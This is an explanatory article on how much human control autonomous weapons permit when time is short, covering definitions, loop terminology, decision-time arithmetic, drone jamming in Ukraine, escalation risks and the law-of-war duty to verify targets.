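# Human Control of Autonomous Weapons When Time Is Short: Target Checks, Abort Windows and Witnesses

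## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to control them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that finds and attacks targets without further human decisions once a person has switched it on. Navies have relied on such weapons since about 1980, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and armed forces now want them for a much wider range of tasks. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much control people should keep over them. Much of that disagreement is about time, because a person needs seconds or minutes to check a target or stop an attack.

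Two definitions are the most widely used. One is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the missing word, but the change makes little difference because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

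The department distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. So a missile sent against one known column is semi-autonomous, and a missile sent to look for any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if both carry the same seeker and explosive. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the difference as one of order: the user of a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target and then activates the weapon, while the user of an autonomous weapon activates it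 first and the weapon then selects the target.

The other definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, and it includes the mechanism that triggers a strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes a weapon that strikes when its sensor readings (heat, shape, speed, weight, a radio signal) fit a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore cannot know in advance which particular object it will hit, or exactly when and where. This mechanism doesn't require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, whereas the US directive leaves mines out.

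### Drones, guided missiles and targeting software

Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Some of the confusion comes from systems that resemble them, such as the familiar armed drone. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) point out in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a pilot flies this kind of drone remotely and a person controls any use of its weapons at all times. Even a drone that navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition if a person still picks what it attacks.

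Fire-and-forget missiles are harder to classify. They steer themselves onto the target after launch, and the crew often cannot call them back. The US military classes them as semi-autonomous because an operator has chosen the target, but for some of them that classification depends on tactics as much as on hardware. A missile that locks on only after launch will home in on whatever its seeker detects, so the crew has to fire it so that the chosen target is probably the only candidate in view when the seeker switches on. CNAS starts its history of this general kind of weapon with the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that from May 1943 homed in on German submarines by sound.

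Decision-support systems recommend targets to people but apply no force themselves. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives three examples. The Pentagon's Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Lattice, made by the company Anduril, merges data from many sensors into one picture. With such software, a person makes at least one decision between the system's output and the use of force. An autonomous weapon applies force without that decision. It is also legally a weapon, so the rules on weapons apply to it directly.

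Not everyone accepts this line. After a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the US directive, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argued in *Defining Autonomy* that software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The argument has some force, because Sari grants that automated steps can reduce the operator's part to confirmation. But decision support still differs from an autonomous weapon in that no attack follows if the person does nothing.

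### In, on and out of the loop

The same question, what happens if nobody acts, separates the three "loop" terms that run through this debate.

With a human *in the loop*, the weapon waits for a person to approve each attack. The American Reaper drone works this way, firing its missiles only when the crew releases them. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks unless a supervising person stops it. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has had an automatic mode of this type since the 1980s, meant for raids too large for a crew to handle target by target. With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon attacks without anyone supervising the individual engagement. One example is Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives on it.

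These terms describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. CNAS notes, for example, that Patriot's crew can quickly take back manual control, which matters when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. The terms also don't match the official categories well. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) equates autonomous weapons with "out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised ones. But the directive's own glossary treats supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, so a weapon called autonomous may or may not have someone watching it.

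Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) reads this standard as one a person can meet by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

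### What is old and what machine learning changes

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships, entered service in 1980. According to Sari, it searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. Sari also reports that more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems of this broad type in 2015, and found that they had raised few questions about their legality.

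The conditions in which these weapons are used explain much of that calm. The ICRC observes that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. CNAS describes an extreme case, CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. No one supervised it, but there were no civilians at that depth, its software ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

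The Pentagon was more hesitant about a weapon meant for looser conditions. After the 1991 Gulf War, it developed LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. The tests succeeded, but CNAS reports that defense leaders refused to field it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack. Any safeguard that depends on communicating with a weapon in flight involves the same trade-off.

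These older weapons use a library of target descriptions. Engineers specify in advance what an approved target looks like to the sensor, and the weapon does not attack anything that fails to match. A machine-learning program instead adjusts itself on many examples until it sorts them correctly, and it can be hard for anyone to work out afterwards what rule it has learned. Such programs can combine several streams of data and recognise targets in more changeable surroundings, so Sari expects them to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and more kinds of place.

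The ICRC objects that a user who cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do is close to firing blind. It worries most about systems whose behaviour can go on changing after activation. CNAS sees a benefit, because better recognition could save lives. Mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and human operators made most of those mistakes. This is a good argument for better recognition software, but a weaker one for removing the person, who could use the same software. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the US military uses any of the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots inside autonomous weapons.

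### The steps of an attack

NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, has a slow targeting process and a fast one. In the slow process, called deliberate targeting, staff work on targets they already know about. They test the intelligence, review whether each target is a lawful military objective, place it on a list and seek approval. Even then, the crew must confirm just before firing that the thing in view is the target on the list, a step called positive identification.

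Dynamic targeting, the fast route, is for targets that staff never foresaw or that turn up too late for the slower process. People apply the same criteria, but less formally and under time pressure.

| Step | What it involves | Where a person can act |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect something of interest | Decides where to look and for what |
| Fix | Analysts or software identify it and establish its position | Questions the identification |
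| Track | Sensors keep it in view | Notices changes, such as civilians arriving |
| Target | Staff check the law and the orders, weigh likely civilian harm and choose a weapon | Approves or refuses the attack |
| Engage | The crew confirms positive identification and fires | Holds fire, or aborts if the weapon allows it |
| Assess | Sensors and analysts examine the result | Decides whether to attack again |

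NATO's full sequence has one more step, "exploit", between engaging and assessing, in which forces gather information from the attack.

With an autonomous weapon, people do much of what the right-hand column lists before the first row begins. They choose the target profile, the search area and the time limit, then activate the weapon, which carries out every step from finding to engaging by itself. A supervisor, if there is one, can intervene along the way. Otherwise, people next act at the assessment, after the damage is done. According to Sari, a weapon has far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters, so for the foreseeable future it should take over only the late tasks, such as matching an object against a profile. These tasks build on choices that people or other systems have already made. No existing system automates target selection from beginning to end.

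### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on the United Kingdom's policy, to describe the control that people must keep over attacks. Horowitz and Scharre summarise its three requirements. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a given object counts as a target, and the attack's likely effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

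The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases in which a person fires a weapon without really controlling it, such as by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for a UN meeting in 2016, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 derive the whole idea from this case and the premise that force applied by a machine without any human control is unacceptable. Article 36 wanted the control to extend to "individual attacks", so general authority over a campaign would not be enough.

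People want human control of autonomous weapons for several reasons, which call for different kinds of control. The first is lawfulness. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who surrender, and attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The ICRC holds that judgements about these rules depend on context and belong to humans. The second reason is responsibility. If a weapon malfunctions and hits a target that its commander never chose, perhaps no one will answer for the deaths. The third is safety, since a faulty weapon could go on to attack many wrong targets. The last is dignity, which the philosopher Peter Asaro traces to rights in the Geneva Conventions. On this view, a decision to kill is a moral judgement that a human should make, even if a machine could stay within the law. An automatic cut-off might therefore satisfy someone who cares about safety, but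 it would not address concerns about dignity.

People disagreed from early on about how strict the standard should be. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on military robots, demanded full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that war has almost never met this standard, because nobody can recall a thrown rock and a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide. They ask instead for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and tested weapons used by trained people. They are right about the rock, but its thrower has picked out someone to hit at the moment of throwing. A later check or a chance to abort is more important with an autonomous weapon because its user has not made that choice.

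Proposals for keeping people in control mostly rely on three safeguards. Target verification means establishing, before an attack, that the particular person or object is a lawful target. An abort window is the period after an attack begins when a person can still stop it. A witness requirement means that a second person must observe the attack or agree to it, or that a checkable record must show who decided on it.

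All three take time, and saving time is a main reason for building these weapons. Horowitz and Scharre note that defensive systems like Phalanx exist because an incoming missile may leave too little time for a human response. The same concern now extends to attacks that people plan with software. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack, arguing that anyone with less time would approve the attack without really reviewing it. ARI's proposal in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) would still let commanders waive the rule and would exempt time-critical defensive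 systems.

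## How much time an engagement leaves for a person

Five seconds, the minimum that ARI wants Congress to guarantee, would be ample in some engagements and impossible in others. For a defender facing an approaching missile, a short sum shows which:

time for a person = (detection range − latest intercept range) ÷ closing speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

The detection range is the distance at which a sensor first picks up the threat. The latest intercept range is the closest the defender can let the threat come before destroying it. The difference between the two ranges, divided by the closing speed, gives the total time available, but the equipment uses part of this. The radar has to track the threat for some seconds to establish its course, and the interceptor has to launch early enough to meet it.

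In the time that remains, a person has to perceive the threat, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. If that person is working remotely, the data link's delay takes up some of that time. The mental steps also have to happen in order. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that an operator who has not yet perceived what is there cannot work out what it means or where a target is heading.

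### A missile approaching a ship

In a hypothetical case, a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres, so low that the curve of the Earth hides it at first. The distance in kilometres at which it comes into view is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. That gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. Suppose also that the crew must destroy the missile at least 5 km away, that tracking takes 8 seconds, and that the interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to fly those 5 km.

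| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from coming into view to the 5 km mark | 75.3 s | 25.1 s |
| Minus tracking | 8 s | 8 s |
| Minus interceptor flight | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Left for a person | about 62 s | about 11.5 s |

If the target is flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the crew has about a minute to decide. At three times that speed, they have less than a fifth as long, because tracking and the interceptor's flight still take the same time. A two-second delay on a data link would hardly matter against the slower target, but would use up about a sixth of the crew's time against the faster one.

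Eleven seconds may still be enough for a real decision. Horowitz and Scharre cite a fighter pilot who has less time than that and, in their view, keeps meaningful control even when the enemy is out of sight and only sensors and computers show where it is. A real decision is harder in a large raid. If twenty of the slower missiles come over the horizon together and one operator has to approve every interception, the operator has about 3 seconds for each. Twenty of the faster missiles would leave little more than half a second for each.

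No one on the ship can change these figures once the missiles are in the air, but the navy could have changed them earlier. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 235 km, which would leave about four minutes even against the faster one. Physics imposes this kind of time pressure, but how severe it is depends partly on what the navy has spent on sensors.

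Even better sensors would not give a person enough time to respond to some threats. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives the example of active protection systems in the Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*. These systems are fitted to armoured vehicles and shoot down rocket-propelled grenades and guided missiles just before they hit. A grenade fired from 100 metres away, at an assumed speed of 300 m/s, arrives in a third of a second, so nobody could approve the shot in time.

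An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that neither human in the loop nor human on the loop works well when time is this short. If a person must approve each attack (in the loop), they may respond too slowly to protect their own forces. If a person supervises and can intervene (on the loop), the system may attack something it shouldn't before they can stop it. That leaves the decision to switch the system on, which a captain can make with much more time.

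Scharre accepts automatic defences of this sort, but he told the US Army's magazine Army AL&T that they do not set a precedent for unsupervised weapons that hunt for targets. He said the equivalent of such a weapon would be to set a warship's Aegis defence system to fully automatic, point the ship at enemy territory and have the whole crew leave.

### Jammed links in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drone pilots often lose the connection before they run out of time. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), by Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, describes a belt along the front where drones make movement close to suicidal and jamming routinely cuts the link between pilot and drone. A Ukrainian commander puts the belt at roughly 25 km deep on each side. Because of the jamming, some drones carry terminal guidance, software that steers them onto a target after the pilot has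 locked onto it. The pilot's part often ends with that lock, hundreds of metres before impact. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes Ukrainian weapons that can complete an attack alone if jamming starts in the last kilometre, perhaps using a library of permitted targets.

At 100 km/h, a plausible speed for a small drone, the last kilometre to its target takes 36 seconds and the last 500 metres take 18. A pilot with a working link could notice a civilian and turn the drone away in that time.

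Commanders decide in advance what a drone will do if the enemy cuts its link to the pilot. An article in Just Security sets out the main options. The drone could be limited to striking fixed targets that a person has already selected, as a cruise missile does, or allowed to hunt for targets of opportunity or fire in self-defence, which would make it an autonomous weapon. A drone that continues towards a target the pilot has locked onto is closer to a cruise missile, but nobody can respond if the scene changes on the way. Commanders can also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no one can jam.

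The military case for autonomy is strongest when jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tighter limits, accepts that a weapon may be useless without autonomy in these conditions. Scharre (2024) adds in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* that electronic warfare units can locate pilots on the ground, who then come under attack. A drone that needs no pilot avoids both problems and can go where no signal reaches. But once the link is lost, nobody can recall a weapon that has made a mistake.

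Carey's evidence supports the conclusion that a pilot near the front often can't intervene after lock-on, but not his broader claim that the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack is "effectively dead". By early 2025, according to an interview with GZERO Media, Ukrainian developers could build a drone that found, identified and struck a target by itself, but the armed forces kept people in the loop because the software made too many false identifications. In December 2025, Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that most drones at the front were still remotely controlled. Practice may have changed since then, but Carey himself acknowledges that people can still approve attacks where the link holds.

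### More targets than people

Time can also run short, regardless of how fast the weapons move, because too few people have to make too many decisions. Suppose that each of 100 drones proposes a target every ten minutes. A single supervisor would have 6 seconds for each request, while ten supervisors sharing the work would have a minute for each.

Armies have trouble finding those supervisors. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian frontline units operate at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard says autonomy is attractive partly because it relieves such shortages. Scharre estimates that 10,000 remotely controlled drones need about 10,000 pilots, whereas one person could launch a swarm of 100 autonomous drones. According to Carey, Ukraine plans to have fewer operators supervise more aircraft, and operators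 already say they face more engagements than they can properly review.

A defender can't always avoid this time pressure, because the attacker decides how many drones to send. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), also by Scharre, predicts that swarms will overwhelm people's ability to respond, and that those who hand more tasks to AI will have to trust it because they can't supervise everything it does.

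An attacking force has more freedom, because it can assign more staff or strike fewer targets. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) identifies data processing as a central bottleneck on speed in battle. If AI removes that bottleneck, the people who approve targets are likely to become the next one. AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran has made this worry familiar. A headquarters that produces targets faster than its staff can check them has created its own shortage of time.

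### The case for acting first

Commanders also want speed because it helps them win. Military writers describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). The side that completes the cycle sooner can act while its information is fresh, and its opponent has to respond to a situation that has already changed. AI mainly speeds up the first two steps by sorting through far more sensor data than a staff could read.

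In a direct duel, militaries will probably automate where shooting a split second earlier makes survival much more likely. Big Think calls this edge the "gunslinger advantage." The same logic applies to the opening hours of a large war. Scharre says US planners expect that in a war over Taiwan, China would launch huge missile salvos at American air bases in the region. If the missiles crater the runways before the aircraft take off, the United States loses much of its ability to respond.

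People also could not direct some tactics in real time. A swarm can attack from several directions at once and rearrange itself as the defender reacts. An article in War on the Rocks describes hundreds of drones that share information and keep changing their behaviour, which a person would struggle to follow. It argues that if such a weapon works better without a human in the loop, militaries will find it hard to justify keeping one for the sake of safety. That is a fair challenge, but any judgement of how well the weapon works has to include the mistakes a person would have caught, and those may appear only in conditions that nobody tested.

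How much time a person can take also depends on the enemy. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Small Wars Journal (2026) raises a moral version of this concern. Restraint that prevents harm is an achievement, but restraint that only makes American forces slower and more vulnerable could cause more harm. Even ARI grants that its five-second rule would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that attack at machine speed.

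The Pentagon made speed an official priority in January 2026. In a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI is a race and that "speed wins". He also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

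Hegseth's demands for speed mostly concern how quickly the department adopts AI. He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum also includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The project's managers must report "operational cycle-time" figures every month, but the memorandum sets no limit on how long a person may take to approve an attack.

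Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles. Removing them may affect human control mainly by reducing testing. A weapon that engineers have tested less is more likely to surprise its supervisor, who then needs more time to recognise the fault.

The wish to act first is the most clearly voluntary of these pressures, since no missile is incoming and no link has failed. But the choice is still constrained, because a commander who waits may give the enemy the first shot.

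### How much delay approval adds

Scharre supports faster adoption of AI, and wrote for CNAS that the January strategy "rightly focuses on speed". He blames the Pentagon's delays on slow procurement and bureaucracy rather than ethical scruples. Yet he sees only two compelling reasons to remove people from the loop entirely: threats that leave no time to respond, and lost communications. He told the Harvard International Review that the existing examples of the first reason are narrow and all defensive.

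If Scharre is right, approval should add little delay in most other attacks, and his own figures support this. The US Army wants to shorten the time between obtaining a satellite image of a target and giving its artillery what it needs to fire. Scharre says this now takes hours and may come down to minutes. If the process took ten minutes, a 30-second approval would account for a twentieth of it. Scharre adds that AI will not make missiles or aircraft fly much faster. He expects an exchange of missile salvos to last several hours, and even a rapid invasion to take days. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that US systems already carry out engagements with some delay built in.

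The argument is weaker for duels and for targets visible only briefly. It fails in cyberspace, where, according to Scharre, attacks have disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. Approving targets also takes people, even when the delay per target is small. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 targets would take more than eight hours of one person's undivided attention. A force can divide that work among more people and lose almost no time, but it has to be willing to pay for them.

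Automation could give people more time to think. If software cuts the time needed to identify a target from an hour to a minute, a commander could spend ten of the saved minutes checking the result and still finish far sooner. Scharre acknowledged this possibility in 2024 but doubted that it would last, because each side would feel compelled to use the saved time to keep up with the other.

### When both sides are automated

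In Scharre's account, that competition produces a spiral in which one side automates part of its targeting to save time, the other automates in response, and the first then has less time than it started with. Chen Hanghui, a scholar at a Chinese army college, has imagined that this might lead to a battlefield "singularity," beyond which combat moves too fast for human decisions.

Speed also makes it harder to keep a small clash from growing. Scharre's example is a drone on patrol near a rival's forces. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz, and in 2023 a Russian fighter interfered with a Reaper over the Black Sea and caused it to crash. Both drones were remotely controlled, so people decided how to respond. An autonomous drone instructed to fire back would have done so. If the other side's defences had also been automatic, they might have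 fired in return before either government knew what had happened.

Each military can test its own software, but it can't test how that software will interact with an enemy's. Neither side can easily tell whether a machine's attack was deliberate. Scharre says a human officer can make sense of a vague instruction to use force in self-defence without starting a war, but he is unsure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

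Scharre compares the danger to a flash crash, in which trading algorithms react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can intervene. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices swing too far, but two armies at war have no equivalent authority to stop them. Scharre admits he doesn't know how anyone could impose a speed limit on warfare.

All of this is a forecast, and Scharre says there are no real historical examples of an accidental war. He also thinks that large-scale combat too fast for people to manage may be 30 or 40 years away, except in cyberspace, where he expects it much sooner. That estimate is uncertain, since he said in the same interview that AI's progress keeps surprising him. But an incident like the one over the Black Sea would require only two armed machines programmed to return fire, not large-scale automation. Scharre proposes an agreement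 for such encounters, modelled on the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent incidents between their navies.

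## The legal duty to verify a target

Under the law of war, attackers must check a target before they strike it, however fast the battle moves. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, applies to anyone who plans an attack or makes the decision to carry it out. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective rather than a civilian or a civilian object, and that no other rule in the protocol protects it. An object counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC regards the duty as customary law, which also binds countries that never ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

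The states that drafted the protocol disagreed about who must verify a target. According to Sari, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically take such precautions. Most states now think the duty covers more people. The British military manual applies it to anyone who has some discretion over how to carry out an attack, from a commander-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire on their own initiative.

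These people must verify the specific object they are about to hit. In Sari's example, mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but the object on the sensor may be a lorry. International judges have read the law in the same way. When the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar stood trial for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the court looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. The possibility that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls was no defence. In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, the judges asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the object, given the information available.

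### What "feasible" means

An early draft would have obliged attackers to ensure that every target was a military objective. Britain objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the negotiators agreed to require only feasible checks. Compliance therefore depends on whether the attacker made every feasible check, not on whether the target turned out to be lawful.

Feasible means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete their information is, and how much danger their troops would face in gathering more. The rule therefore requires more verification from a headquarters that has watched a building for a week than from a patrol under fire.

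This definition gives time pressure some legal weight. In July 2023 the US Department of Defense added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets to its Law of War Manual (Lieber Institute, *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, 2023). When it announced the change, the department said the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of what they know.

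The ICRC argues that attackers can't use a lack of time as an excuse if their own choice of weapon caused it. Suppose a weapon selects and strikes targets too quickly for anyone to intervene. The rules on precautions may require the attacker to use a different weapon if a feasible alternative would let a person intervene to spare civilians. This seems right, because otherwise an attacker could escape almost all of the duty by choosing a faster weapon. The argument is weaker for a ship's crew under missile attack, since the enemy sets the pace and a slower defence may not work.

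### How certain an attacker must be

The protocol requires attackers to presume civilian status in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt triggers this presumption. The ICRC's 1987 commentary calls for attackers to seek more information even if their doubt is slight. Many military lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

Sari's survey of national manuals shows how far states differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The United Kingdom gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if there is "substantial doubt". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith and rules out mere speculation, so American forces may not, for example, attack a man simply because he is of military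 age.

The American position changed in 2023. The DoD manual had previously warned that presuming civilian status might encourage defenders to stop keeping their forces apart from civilians. The new text, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A second Lieber Institute commentary on the revision argues that the standard is still unclear. Good faith depends on what the commander sincerely believed, but a ban on speculation implies that the belief needs some objective basis. According to the commentary, the manual does not make clear whether a commander who decides honestly but unreasonably has broken the law.

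Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the certainty required depends on the situation, not on a fixed threshold. Sari agrees, and would weigh the military advantage against the danger of misidentifying the target. On this view, a commander could act on weaker evidence against a launcher about to fire on a city than against a parked supply truck.

This is awkward for an autonomous weapon, which typically compares a match score with a threshold set in advance. A good score also doesn't translate directly into legal certainty. Suppose a weapon recognises 95 per cent of rocket launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of lorries for launchers. In an area with 10 launchers and 50 lorries, it will on average flag 9.5 launchers and 1 lorry, so about 90 per cent of its matches will be correct. In an area with 10 launchers and 500 lorries, the same weapon at the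 same settings will on average flag 9.5 launchers and 10 lorries. Slightly fewer than half of its matches will be correct, which fails even Norway's test. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to know roughly what else is in the area, and traffic may change after launch.

### The four tasks in NATO's procedures

Sari divides verification into four tasks. Attackers gather information about a possible target and its surroundings, then assess how reliable it is. They classify the target under the law. Finally, they confirm that what they are about to hit is the target they classified, which Sari calls individuation. Article 57 expressly mentions only the legal classification. Sari derives the other three tasks from the ordinary meaning of "verify", from the reference to "the objectives to be attacked" and from the drafting history.

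No single step in NATO's deliberate or dynamic targeting covers all four.

| Task | Deliberate (planned) targeting | Dynamic (fast) targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff discover candidate targets and build a folder on each | Find and fix |
| Assessing reliability | Quality control of the intelligence | No separate step |
| Classifying in law | Legal advice as the folder develops, then formal validation and the commander's approval | The "target" step, together with approval |
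| Confirming the object | Positive identification just before firing | Tracking from the fix onwards, then positive identification |

In deliberate targeting, staff validate a target from a folder, perhaps weeks before anyone fires, and the facts can change in the meantime. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit inside has moved elsewhere, and it tells staff to review their target lists constantly. Norway's manual requires forces that lose sight of a person to identify that person again. The duty to verify therefore continues until the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the target in the folder.

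Positive identification can also fail to establish that a target is lawful. Sari cites the scholar Merel Ekelhof, who points out that a crew may satisfy the formal procedure with a single intelligence source that gives no indication either way.

In dynamic targeting, one small team may perform all the tasks in immediate succession. The "target" step combines the legal classification with the commander's approval, and Sari's account has no separate stage for testing the intelligence. This gap is worrying because Sari also considers that test hard to automate. Judging whether a source is credible usually takes qualitative assessment that is hard to turn into rules for a computer. Software can therefore speed up the finding and matching while staff have less and less time to check whether the underlying information is true.

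The Cove describes an Australian commander who must take responsibility within ninety seconds for the target recommendations of an AI system they neither built nor reviewed. That may be enough time to compare a picture with a description, but it is hardly enough to find out where the description came from.

Lawyers are already debating how the duty applies to decision-support software. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) reports that US officials confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That confirmation covered the operation in general and doesn't establish that software picked out the school in Minab. A recommendation from such software is only one more piece of information, and the people who act on it still have to assess its reliability.

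### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari uses two weapons to show how the tasks shift from people to machines. With the first, the Harpy, people decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set how closely a signal must match. Nobody needs to know where the radars are, because the Harpy attacks the source of any matching signal in its assigned area. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

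The second case is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael. It uses a camera and machine learning to recognise types of target. In its standard use, the pilot chooses the target type and assigns a particular target to each weapon. Rafael lets customers decide, through their rules of engagement, whether a weapon that can't find its assigned target may attack another. The company has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade.

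Sari's hypothetical version goes further. It searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions nobody knows. It classifies each vehicle it finds, ranks the ones that qualify, divides its attack among them and tracks them until impact.

| Task | Harpy | System modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon listens for emissions | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
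| Assessing reliability | People set the required match; the weapon applies it to radar signals | People set the required confidence; the weapon applies it to learned visual features |
| Classifying in law | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon later alters its own profiles or thresholds |
| Confirming the object | The weapon, from the emission itself | The weapon, from learned features and then by tracking |

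The division of tasks between human and weapon looks similar for the Harpy and the SPICE-type weapon, but the SPICE-type weapon contributes much more to verifying the target. The Harpy searches for a hostile radar's signal, which is the feature that defines its category of targets. The SPICE-type weapon relies on visual features that usually accompany an artillery piece but don't make it a lawful target. A decoy or a burnt-out gun might have the same features.

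The two weapons also differ in how long they must track a target. In Sari's account, the Harpy strikes as soon as it has confirmed a radar. The other weapon has to track the same vehicle from detection to impact. If the vehicle passes behind a building and the weapon starts tracking a different one on the other side, the earlier classification no longer applies.

Sari's last concern is weapons that learn. People may fix the legal classification before launch, but if the weapon then adjusts its own profiles or thresholds, it becomes hard to tell whether the weapon is still applying their classification or making a new one.

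Even the Harpy's method has limits. If both armies use the same model of radar, a match with the library may identify the model without showing which side the radar belongs to. The signal also does not show what is next to the radar.

### Before activation or after detection

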